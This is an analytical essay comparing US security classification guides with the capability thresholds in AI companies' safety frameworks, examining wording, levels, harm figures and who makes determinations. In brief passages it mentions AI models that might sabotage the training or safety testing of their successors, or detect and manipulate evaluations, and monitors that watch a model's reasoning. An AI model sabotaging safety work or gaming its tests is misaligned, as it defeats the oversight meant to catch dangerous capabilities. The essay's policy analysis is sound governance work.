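# Writing and applying dangerous capability thresholds for AI: lessons from security classification guides

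## What classification guides and capability thresholds do

A security classification guide is a government document that lists specific items of information, such as the range of a radar, and gives each item's level of secrecy, the reason for it and how long it lasts. Guides let the many people who handle secrets mark new documents consistently, without having to work out each time what an adversary could do with each fact. A capability threshold, set in a policy that an AI company publishes, describes an ability at which a model needs stronger protection, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Both turn a broad idea of harm into a rule that other people can apply to specific cases.

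### How the United States classifies information

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the present rules for the executive branch. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have had a part in producing it. The information must fall within one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and the development of weapons of mass destruction. The official must also determine that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

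The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure could be expected to cause. Information is Top Secret if its unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage to the national security". For Secret the term is "serious damage", and for Confidential it is just "damage". The three definitions are otherwise identical, so an official choosing between levels has only the wording of the damage clause to go on, and no scale for measuring the damage. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, called the shared phrase "damage to the national security" vague and urged Congress to define it strictly.

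Only an original classification authority, an official empowered in writing to decide in the first instance that information is secret, may make this judgement. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials whom the President designates have this power and can delegate it to other officials by name or position, but only to as many as the work requires. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the system, counted 1,661 delegations across 19 agencies in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025): 694 for Top Secret, 963 for Secret and four for Confidential. An employee without the authority who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to an agency that has the authority, which then has 30 days to decide.

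Almost everyone else who marks a document does so as a derivative classifier, someone who follows a guide or an already classified source. Suppose an analyst writes a memo that includes a figure from a Secret report. The analyst marks the memo Secret, identifies the source, adds their name and position, and carries over the date the secrecy ends. The analyst does not judge whether disclosing the figure would cause serious damage, because the order obliges derivative classifiers to respect the original decision. According to ISOO, people who hold a security clearance generally have this lesser authority.

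Derivative decisions vastly outnumber original ones. ISOO's *Report to the President* for fiscal year 2016 gave 39,240 original decisions and an estimated 55.2 million derivative ones, or about 1,400 to one. These figures are rough because they add up dozens of agency estimates based on inconsistent and sometimes unreliable sampling (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). The next year's count, the last available according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, was 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or about 840 to one. ISOO then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were so poor. Still, no plausible sampling error would change the basic picture that a small group judges harm and a very large one copies the result.

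The order requires every agency with original classification authority to prepare guides and to add its new original decisions to them promptly. An official entitled to classify at the highest level that a guide uses must approve it personally and in writing. Most classification decisions could in principle come straight from a guide, but in practice people often work from older documents. ISOO's *1991 Annual Report* broke down a sample of 476 derivative decisions from the period of the Gulf War and found that 18% cited a guide, 22% cited a single source, and 60% cited several. The sample is old and from wartime, so it is weak evidence about habits today, but it shows why a guide matters even to people who never open it. They copy markings from older documents into new ones, and those markings should trace back to an original decision, which the guide exists to record. If that decision was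 badly worded or wrong, people who had no duty to think about damage can repeat the fault in thousands of later markings.

### How AI companies set capability thresholds

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy linking its models' capabilities to safeguards. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers drew on these frameworks for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. The California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

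*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. The companies derive these thresholds from threat models, which describe plausible ways a model could lead to catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

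OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability and defines two levels in each, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented new pathways. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

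Companies measure what a model can do by running tests called evaluations. Some are sets of expert questions. Others measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with a stated baseline. METR reports that Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, by running uplift trials with novices, testing how well the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on a public benchmark of laboratory knowledge.

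Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because test results alone do not settle it. This decision is called a determination. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide the question. Its experts draft a Risk Report that discusses, among other things, whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then rule on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release.

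A company can also make a precautionary determination, in which it treats a threshold as crossed because it cannot exclude the possibility. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI based this conclusion on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It had not shown that Astra could do everything in the Critical description. It had assessed earlier models at High.

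OpenAI applied the safeguards at once. It moved work on the model into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy. It began using automated monitors to check the model's written reasoning so that staff could interrupt risky activity. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

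### Where the two systems correspond and where they part

| | Classification | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Harm standard | Damage to national security from unauthorised disclosure | Severe or catastrophic harm from a model's use, theft or behaviour |
| Rule writer | Original classification authority | The company that develops the model |
| Rule user | Derivative classifier, in most cases anyone with a clearance | The company's own evaluators and executives |
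| Level | Confidential, Secret, Top Secret | Different in each framework; High and Critical at OpenAI |
| Protection triggered | Markings, secure handling, access only for authorised people | Security for the weights, limits on access, filters and monitoring of use |
| Overseer | ISOO, under the President | Mainly company boards and reviewers whom the company selects, with some legal duties |

Classification guides and capability thresholds differ most in the table's row for the rule user. A guide has to work for a stranger who cannot call its author and who may be in another agency, years later. The people who apply a threshold work for the company that wrote it, decide about a handful of models a year, and can ask a colleague what an unclear phrase means. A company can therefore use looser wording than an agency can, but this makes its determinations harder for outsiders to check, because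 they have only the published words.

The two systems also rate different things. An official who classifies a fact estimates the harm that would come from other people learning it, and the remedy is to keep it from them. A company usually builds a model for people to use. It can offer the model to millions while blocking certain requests, or open the blocked functions to vetted users. Neither option has a real equivalent for a secret, because a reader either knows it or does not. Some of the harms that companies worry about involve no outsider. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that are widely used inside AI companies and could sabotage the training or safety testing of their successors. The comparison with classification holds best for theft, because stolen model weights are much like a leaked document.

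Classification guides and capability thresholds also differ in legal force. Executive Order 13526 binds federal agencies, which may not create their own classification levels, and an official who fails to classify properly can face sanctions. Most capability thresholds are company policy, which the company can rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language in February 2026 and had revised the policy four more times by July. The current version describes the policy as a voluntary framework.

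The difference in legal force between classification guides and capability thresholds is easy to overstate. As the Knight First Amendment Institute notes, American secrecy rests almost entirely on executive orders, so a president can change most of the rules without Congress. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers. Law has also begun to cover developers' frameworks. Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, though the developer still chooses where to set them. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. At the US federal level, a presidential order of June 2026 calls on developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access,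 but McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, describes the sharing as voluntary.

The last difference, and probably the most troublesome, is in the thing being rated. A document's text doesn't change. Its sensitivity may fade, which is why officials set an end date when they classify it, but two people who disagree about its level are at least reading the same words. A model's ability shows up only through testing, and better testing can reveal more of it. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations in the first year under the policy had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. By February 2026 the company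 faced a different difficulty. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. The company also warns in its current policy that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests, which people who classify documents don't have to allow for.

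These differences affect what counts as a mistake. In classification, rating information too high is called overclassification, and it means marking information secret, or at a higher level, when the harm standard does not support it. Rating too low means leaving information unmarked, or marking it at too low a level, when its disclosure could reasonably be expected to do the damage described. With a capability threshold, a company rates a model too high when it treats the model as having an ability it lacks, and too low when it places the model below a threshold that fuller testing would show it has crossed.

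Later events do not reliably reveal either kind of error. An official predicts the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause, so a harmless leak does not prove that the marking was wrong. Similarly, if later tests had shown that Astra fell short of Critical, OpenAI would have overrated the model but still applied its precaution properly.

The two systems handle doubt in opposite ways. The Obama administration wrote into the order that officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need, and that they must choose the lower level when in doubt between two. OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra in favor of the higher level. Each rule counters a different temptation. Officials seldom face personal consequences for classifying too much, while a company that declares a threshold crossed may face a large bill. Anthropic gave this as one reason for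 rewriting its policy in 2026. According to Williams and Freund, the older version could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached the next threshold.

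## How a guide turns a harm standard into usable entries

The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) is a manual for people who write classification guides. It has applied to every military service and defence agency since January 2025. It divides the work into thirteen steps, and drafting begins only at step eleven. Before that, writers check that the information is eligible for classification, look for existing guides that cover it, work out what advantage it gives the United States, and set a classification level and end date for each item.

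### From three kinds of damage to described effects

The manual contains a table that links the three degrees of damage in Executive Order 13526 to effects an official can look for. In condensed form:

| | Confidential | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | High | Extreme | Catastrophic |
| Effect on functions | An organisation cannot perform one or more of its primary functions | It cannot perform a significant proportion of them | Catastrophic or disastrous loss of an operation, capability or service |
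| Examples | Obstacles to making or running policy | Disrupted foreign relations; disclosure of significant military plans; compromise of significant technical developments | Armed attack on the US or an ally; compromise of vital defence plans; disclosure of sensitive intelligence sources; loss of life |

The row on functions is the most useful to an official. Suppose an enemy who learned a radio's frequencies could jam it, and the unit using the radio has five main jobs. The row points to Confidential if jamming would stop one job and to Secret if it would stop four. The official can ask an engineer, who may well know which jobs depend on the radio even without an opinion about "serious damage to the national security."

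The examples are less reliable. "Loss of life" appears only under Top Secret, with no number of deaths or probability. Read literally, this would make a single patrol's departure time Top Secret, because an ambush could kill a soldier. The row on functions would put the same fact at a much lower level, and the table has no rule for choosing between the two.

The official's duty to identify or describe the damage applies separately to each item in the guide. The department expects officials to be ready to put the specific damage in writing if someone challenges the marking or requests the document under the Freedom of Information Act, or if the matter reaches a court. The Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Original Classification Authority Desktop Reference* (2012), a Pentagon training aid, only recommended that officials write down the damage when they made the decision, so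 that their successors would know the reasoning. Under the 2025 manual, every classified entry carries a short damage statement.

The duty to describe damage also works as a test of whether to classify at all. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee, argued in the second volume of *Security Classification of Information* (1993) that if an official cannot express a reason for classifying information, or can give only a vague one, the information probably should not be classified. One large exception is information from a foreign government, which the department presumes would cause damage if disclosed.

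### Finding what deserves protection

Before choosing a level, an official has to know what the country stands to lose. In the introductory volume of the same work, Quist described classification as a way to control information that gives a nation a significant advantage over its adversaries, or that stops them from gaining an advantage that could damage it. An author who starts with the labels may be tempted to mark a whole project Secret because it sounds important, even though most information about it may be harmless or already public.

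The Department of Defense applies this reasoning to hardware. A component is not secret just because the product containing it is. Officials cannot classify an ordinary, unmodified commercial part, even when a secret product depends on it, but they may be able to classify the fact that the project uses it. For example, the use of a common frequency-control circuit could reveal something about the system around it. The guide's author therefore has to identify the exact fact that reveals the secret.

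An invented project shows how the analysis works. Heron is an unmanned balloon that carries cameras above a border. Each site has one balloon, which stays up for a day or more and then has to land for servicing.

The author begins by establishing the state of the art: what others have published at home and abroad, what the United States knows but has not published, what friendly and unfriendly countries know but have not published, and how much foreigners have learned about the unpublished American work. If companies openly sell Heron's fabric and cameras, this step removes both from consideration.

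The author then looks for the advantage, using ten groups of questions in the manual. The performance questions cover what the system does better, faster or cheaper than anything like it, and whether a published figure would help an enemy or prompt another country to catch up. The answer can favour publicity, since a government may want to publicise a capability as a show of force. The lead-time questions cover how long the United States took to reach this point, how much sooner a rival could get there with the details, and how long the lead will realistically last. These answers later help the author set the end date. Other groups cover surprise, specifications, manufacturing methods and links to other projects.

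Heron's maximum endurance is secret because it is a weakness, not because the balloon gives its owners a lead in technology. The manual covers weaknesses in a separate group of questions about whether knowing a weak point would help someone plan around it. A smuggler who knows this limit knows the longest possible wait before the balloon comes down. Another question in the group is whether someone could use AI to piece the capability together from scattered data.

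The last group covers whether secrecy would work, for how long, and whether some other protection would do as well. The Department of Defense's previous manual, *Instructions for Developing Security Classification Guides* (2013), barred officials from classifying information if there was no reasonable possibility of protecting it from unauthorised disclosure. Anyone near a Heron site can watch the balloon rise and land, so classifying its launch and landing times would achieve little. Its maximum endurance is easier to protect, provided that routine flights stay well short of it.

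The 2025 manual also lists more than a hundred kinds of data to consider, from a missile's miss distance to the number of spare parts in stock. Being on the list does not justify classifying an item. The official must still find that it meets the damage standard, and may not classify it if there is significant doubt.

### Rules for drafting an entry

The Department of Defense requires each entry to have exactly one level. Authors may not write a range such as "Unclassified to Secret", or use "at a minimum" to give only the lowest level. Both forms leave the decision to the derivative classifier, who has no authority to make it and may not know what the author intended. Two people can then follow the same guide and mark the same fact differently. In 2013 the department still allowed a range if the author spelled out when each level applied, for example Confidential when a document reveals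 one fact and Secret when it reveals two. Authors must now write a separate entry for each case, so the user only has to find the matching one.

Each entry has to describe the information specifically enough that users don't need to call the author's office. NASA's *Handbook for Writing Security Classification Guides (SCG)* (2014) contains sample entries that meet this standard and others that don't. One covers "specific perimeter security deficiencies" at the site where the agency stores classified aircraft parts, and a security officer could apply it without help. Another classifies "specific details on sensitive aspects of joint projects" as Confidential but leaves the user to decide which aspects are sensitive, a decision the guide should make.

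A guide must also list things that are not classified. If it lists only secrets, a user who cannot find an item cannot tell whether the author judged it harmless or forgot it. A cautious user may mark it as classified anyway. Entries for unclassified items also show how much of a subject is secret. For example, if a guide lists a balloon's approximate endurance as public and its exact maximum as Confidential, a press officer knows that a brochure can include only the approximate figure.

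Each classified entry needs a reason, which the guide's author gives by citing one of the order's eight categories of eligible information. This requirement prevents an official from classifying something merely because it is awkward or commercially valuable, but the citation explains little, because a category such as "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" could describe thousands of facts.

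The entry also needs a date or an independently verifiable event that ends the classification. If the author chooses an event, the entry must also give a latest date, in case the event never happens. Classification can normally last up to 25 years, with exceptions for the identities of human intelligence sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The end date does not depend on the classification level, because a very damaging secret can be short-lived. In a sample entry from NASA, a weakness in a building's perimeter stays Confidential for two years or until the day after it is fixed, whichever comes first.

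The Department of Defense requires three statements below each classified entry. The "value" statement explains why the information needs protection at that level. The "damage" statement describes the harm that disclosure could be expected to cause. The "unclassified" statement gives users a way to discuss the subject openly, or tells them that they can't. One example in the department's manual covers intelligence that reveals methods more advanced than those in universities or companies. The value is a technical advantage. The damage is that adversaries could copy the technology or adjust their deception to defeat it. The unclassified statement allows staff to say that the agency wants to use new technologies.

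These explanations matter because no author can foresee every document. A user who knows why a fact is secret can recognise it in different words, and can also tell when a similar-looking sentence doesn't reveal it. Quist called a stated reason optional but strongly recommended. Quist also reported that in 1970 the Pentagon had named the lack of a specific rationale as one of three major factors in overclassification. The support for this practice comes from the experience of people who ran classification programmes, many of whom had reached the same view, rather than from measured error rates.

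The U.S. Army's *Standardized Methodology for Making Classification Decisions*, a 2006 memo and tutorial, warned that engineers, testers and operators seldom read the front section of a classification guide and often ignore notes outside the table. It advised authors to put clarifications in the table's remarks column. It also recommended drafting the guide in a working group that includes engineers, operators and logistics staff, and keeping a separate record of why the group chose each level. A federal regulation reproduced on FindLaw also encourages authors to consult the people who will use the guide.

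### A bad entry and better ones

A careless author might cover Heron in one line:

| Information | Level | Reason | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant details of Heron's performance and weaknesses | Confidential to Secret | National security | When no longer sensitive |

An analyst who wants to write "Heron landed on Tuesday after 31 hours" still has to decide whether 31 hours is significant, choose one of two levels, and guess when the sensitivity will end. The reason given doesn't help, because it applies equally to all classified information.

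A better author would split the line:

| Information | Level | Reason | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron carries cameras and can stay up for more than a day | Unclassified | | |
| Time of any launch or landing | Unclassified | | |
| Heron's maximum endurance in hours | Confidential | Capabilities of a system relating to national security | Ten years after the document's date, or when Heron retires, if sooner |
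| Any unrepaired fault that would let an outsider force Heron to land | Secret | Vulnerabilities of a system relating to national security | The day after engineers repair it on every balloon, or ten years after the document's date, if sooner |

The analyst can now see that Tuesday's flight is unclassified. The two secrets have different levels because disclosing them would do different amounts of damage. Knowing the maximum endurance would help a smuggler plan a crossing, while knowing the fault could let someone bring down the balloons at every site. The fault is classified at the higher level but might stay secret for only a few weeks.

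The three statements for maximum endurance could run as follows:

- **Value:** People who do not know how long Heron can stay up have to assume that it may still be watching.
- **Damage:** Smugglers would know the longest they need to wait for a gap, and could plan crossings around it.
- **Unclassified:** Heron can stay up for more than a day.

### Harmless items that reveal a secret together

Several unclassified facts can reveal a secret when combined. Officials call classifying such a combination "classification by compilation." The Department of Defense allows it if the combination reveals a connection that no single item reveals, and if disclosing that connection would cause damage. A collection does not qualify just because it is large. The same principle can raise a set of Confidential items to Secret.

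The U.S. Army illustrated the problem with a base whose deployment dates are Confidential. An observer notices more supplies, several florist deliveries and many troops arriving at once. None of these facts is classified, but together they suggest that a deployment is about to begin. The Army advised guide authors to describe the effect of disclosure so that users could recognise revealing combinations.

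Entries for combinations of information easily become vague. The chapter *Classification of Compilations of Information*, also by Quist, describes guides under which an inventory report on communications security equipment is unclassified but a "substantially complete" list for a whole facility is classified. Nobody has defined "substantially complete", which could mean 75% of the items or 99%. A user who picks a figure makes an original classification decision without the authority to do so. Quist cites a similar puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are secret, but it is unclear what level applies to the locations of 23 silos, or of 499.

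Quist wanted to stop classifying collections of unclassified items unless the compiler adds something substantive, such as an expert's judgement about which items are reliable. If the items are public, an adversary can collect them too. Quist relied on what the Energy Department's guides call the keystone principle: if the whole picture is secret, at least one piece must be secret too. For Heron, a year of test logs might be sensitive as a set. Each log gives one flight's launch and landing times, which are unclassified, but the full set shows the longest flight. A Pentagon author could classify the full set. Under the keystone principle, the author would instead classify only the logs of the longest flights.

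A reporter once asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major Army combat units, when an Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified. A federal district court ordered their release, reasoning that different people could request the ratings one at a time. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1982, deferring to the Army's reading of its own regulation and accepting that the combined ratings were more sensitive than individual ones. By then the Army had already changed the regulation to make each unit's ratings Confidential, the remedy Quist favoured.

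The keystone principle is easier to apply, because a user can mark a document without knowing what other documents it might be combined with. However, it makes more individual records secret, and it fails when the government controls none of the pieces, as with a florist's deliveries. An entry for the combination at least warns staff not to write down the conclusion, although it cannot stop an observer outside the gate from reaching it.

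### Agreeing with other guides

When two guides cover the same fact, the looser one determines how well it is protected. If the Navy marks a sensor's range Secret but the Air Force publishes it, the Navy's marking does not keep it secret. The Department of Defense therefore requires guide writers to search a central index of guides before they start and to coordinate with other organisations before they finish. If another official has already classified the information, the writer must not classify it again and should refer users to the existing guide.

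The rule for similar information is less strict. When two organisations give it different levels, both officials must know about the difference and both guides must address it accurately. In 2013 the Department of Defense stated a stronger duty. The responsible officials had to resolve conflicts, and authors had to explain different levels where the data were similar but not the same. The index covers Top Secret guides, but the Pentagon's central repository does not hold them, so an author who sees one listed still has to find someone who can check it.

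### How nuclear guides differ

The Energy Department's guides for nuclear weapons information start from a presumption of secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information that fits the legal definition is "born classified", meaning secret from the moment it exists, whereas ordinary national security information is unclassified until an official decides otherwise. As Quist explains, nobody has to find that disclosure would cause damage, and the secrecy has no end date. Officials still choose a classification level, but the main questions are whether the information fits the definition and whether the government has already declassified it.

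This makes entries for unclassified information far more important. In the first years after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government had declassified little, and scientists could not tell which findings they were free to publish. Two writers of the time urged the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, to issue detailed catalogues of what was not restricted. They wanted to free scientists from the "intolerable fear" that every publication might break the law.

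The nuclear guides also provide the best historical example of why a guide should give reasons for its entries. In the early and mid-1970s, reviewers went through several million classified documents to see which they could release, and made many errors. The Energy Department concluded that its guides for weapons work were inadequate, and in the late 1970s it began writing new ones that tried to explain specifically why each kind of information was classified. Declassification reviewers depend heavily on such explanations because they have to judge whether a decades-old reason for secrecy still holds.

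### What the procedure leaves vague

The drafting rules can make an entry clear without making the choice of level less subjective. The Pentagon's table lists disclosing "significant" military plans as an example for Secret and compromising "vital" defence plans as one for Top Secret, but the manual defines neither word. The row on functions has the same weakness. For the unit with five jobs, an official can easily place the loss of one or four, but must use their own judgment to decide whether two is a "significant proportion".

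The U.S. Army tried to solve this problem in 2006. Its memo called the three damage phrases "subjective" and promised a standard method for deciding objectively which one applied. Officials were to check which statements applied from a list for each level. But one statement under Secret concerned a significant impairment to the flow of "sensitive" information to national policymakers, and its counterpart under Top Secret replaced "sensitive" with "critical". The Army also told officials to consider the next level up if more than one statement applied, so a single harm could raise the classification just because two statements described it. The list gave officials a basis for discussion and a record of their reasoning, but they could still disagree about whether information was "sensitive" or "critical".

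Some guides are vague because stating classified details would make the guide itself classified, and fewer people could then use it. Quist complained of guides that classified "significant advances" in a technology without defining them, and of others that listed an aircraft's operating speed as classified without giving the speed. A user who finds a speed in a report can't tell whether it is the classified one unless the guide states the figure. For most scientific and technical subjects, Quist accepted that the guide would have to be classified to include such details. The Army advised guide writers to make every attempt to keep the guide unclassified and to put classified details in a supplement.

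The 2025 manual's three statements help most here, because the author has to explain why an item needs its particular level. But they don't give officials a common scale for judging damage. Two officials could follow all thirteen steps and describe the same damage to the same radar, yet one could call it "serious" and the other "exceptionally grave".

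## How capability thresholds measure up as written rules

Readers can judge a capability threshold as they would an entry in a classification guide, by checking whether it names a specific subject, assigns one level, gives a reason, describes the harm, states what is excluded and sets a baseline for comparison. Thresholds are harder to write than guide entries, though, because companies often have to describe abilities that no model has yet and harms that have never happened.

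The current thresholds come from documents issued at different times. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed an approach that went beyond that framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In September, OpenAI still used the 2025 wording to explain how it was assessing Astra.

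OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but defines harm differently.

### How much harm counts

| Document | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic risk | The most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems |
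| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | Includes a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in one incident |

Anthropic deliberately sets no figure for "catastrophic risk". It explains in a footnote that it uses the term in its "plain meaning" and covers laws that set specific figures, such as California's Senate Bill 53, in separate compliance documents. OpenAI uses two sets of figures. The lower set, 50 deaths or $1 billion, comes from the document that serves as its official framework under the California law.

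"Thousands" of casualties means at least 2,000, which is 40 times the lower figure of 50, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least 200 times the lower figure of $1 billion. Suppose a gang uses a model to shut down a region's hospitals and payment systems, killing 80 people and costing $6 billion. The attack would easily meet OpenAI's legal definition but fall far below the company's own definition of severe harm. It probably wouldn't count under the plain meaning of Anthropic's wording either, though there is no figure to check it against.

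Numbers like these improve on the Pentagon's damage table, which lists "loss of life" without a count. But they measure only the size of an event, and a threshold must also account for its likelihood. A one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance of 3,000 deaths involve the same severe harm. OpenAI's legal definition covers only "foreseeable and material" risks and does not specify what probability makes a risk material.

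Google DeepMind comes closest to combining the size and likelihood of harm. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company looked for scenarios in which the model could give attackers enough uplift to add expected harm "at a severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts the same as the certain loss of a thousand lives. The company based its estimates on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. It called them highly uncertain because there is little historical data, and used them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritise.

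### From harm to levels

Classification levels differ by how much damage disclosure could cause, whereas OpenAI separates High from Critical by whether the danger is of a new kind. A reader can tell the two apart without a scale of damage, by asking whether anyone could have done the same thing before.

The distinction works well in biology, where High concerns known agents and Critical mostly concerns new ones. It is less clear in cybersecurity. One route to High is to automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. One route to Critical is to devise and carry out novel attacks on "hardened" targets, given only a broad goal. An evaluator therefore has to decide how strong defences must be for a target to count as "hardened" rather than "reasonably hardened", and how original an attack must be to count as novel. The other route to Critical is to find and exploit zero-day flaws, which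 are unknown to the software's maker, without human help in "many" well-defended critical systems, but OpenAI does not say how many.

OpenAI once had four levels. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz regretted the loss of Low and Medium because they had given people a scale on which to compare models. Mowshowitz accepted that they no longer changed any decision, since every decent model was at least Medium and everyone agreed that a Medium model could be released.

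OpenAI has since brought back something similar in its Frontier Governance Framework, which sorts capabilities into three tiers. For biology, the wording of Tiers 2 and 3 is almost identical to that of High and Critical. Tier 1 covers models that add little to what a search engine provides, or that give minor help to experts. It works like the unclassified entries in a guide, because it shows the user what falls below the threshold. One of its examples is step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, which a cautious evaluator might otherwise place in a higher tier.

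The near-identical wording makes it unclear whether OpenAI derived its thresholds from its definitions of harm. Essentially the same sentence about novices and known biological threats defines both High, where the standard of harm is thousands of casualties, and Tier 2, where it is 50 deaths. If the company had derived the threshold from the amount of harm, the much lower figure should have produced a lower threshold. OpenAI could reply that a novice with a working biological weapon might exceed either figure, but that reply is weaker for cyberattacks, which could easily cost $1 billion without coming near hundreds of billions.

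Google DeepMind calls its main levels Critical Capability Levels. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines each level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need for one of them. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for "significant" risks that arise at a lower level of ability. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, describes the response to a tracked level as proportionate to the risk. Choosing between "significant" and "severe" is similar to the choice classification officials make between "serious" and "exceptionally grave" damage.

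For each critical level, Google DeepMind also sets an "alert threshold". A model that reaches it might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Classification guides have no equivalent and don't need one, because a document does not gradually become more secret while an analyst works on it. If a model reaches the alert threshold but is found to be well short of the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold.

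Anthropic has largely given up numbered levels. Under its May 2025 policy, it could deploy a model with AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) safeguards if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had crossed a threshold if the stronger ASL-3 safeguards were in place. The current policy uses these labels only for protections the company already has. For more capable models, it describes what a developer should be able to argue, for example that using the model or stealing its weights will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had found that fixed lists of controls were "overly rigid" and that thresholds did not fall naturally into discrete levels.

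A derivative classifier needs a marking to copy, so a guide entry without a level would be useless. Anthropic's staff can do without a level because a table in the policy lists the planned protections next to each threshold. However, the table has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry.

For novel chemical and biological weapons, the two columns list quite different protections for a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider set of uses. It recommends that the industry defend against well-funded and well-staffed attackers, which would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends to the industry for non-novel weapons, but makes no such prediction for novel ones. It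 also says it cannot commit to following the industry column unilaterally.

### The chemical and biological thresholds, word by word

Anthropic's two chemical and biological thresholds are good examples for examining drafting, because they appear in the same table and the company has defined one much more precisely than the other. OpenAI's equivalents serve as a comparison.

| | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Anthropic, novel weapons | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical |
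|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | An expert, or nobody, if the model can do the work through connected equipment |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | Replaces a specialist of whom there are only, say, hundreds | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Enables the expert, or completes the whole process without a person |
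| Scale of harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse | Any known biological or chemical threat | For an expert's new threat, "highly dangerous"; for the model working alone, any regulated or novel biological threat |
| Baseline | None | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | None |

The threshold for non-novel weapons is clearest about whom the model has to help. An evaluator can recruit science graduates for a trial and know that they fit the description. The threshold is also fairly clear about the task. The model has to help people make or obtain a weapon and also deploy it, so help with only one of these stages arguably falls short.

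The amount of help is much harder to settle. Suppose one in 1,000 graduates who attempted such a project would succeed alone, and three would succeed with the model. One evaluator could call this help "significant" because the success rate has tripled. Another could disagree because 997 people still fail. Both would be using the word in an ordinary sense, and Anthropic doesn't specify in a footnote which reading it intends.

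The threshold also does not specify what the graduates have without the model. They might have only a library, or a search engine, or another company's chatbot. The same trial could produce a different result with each comparison.

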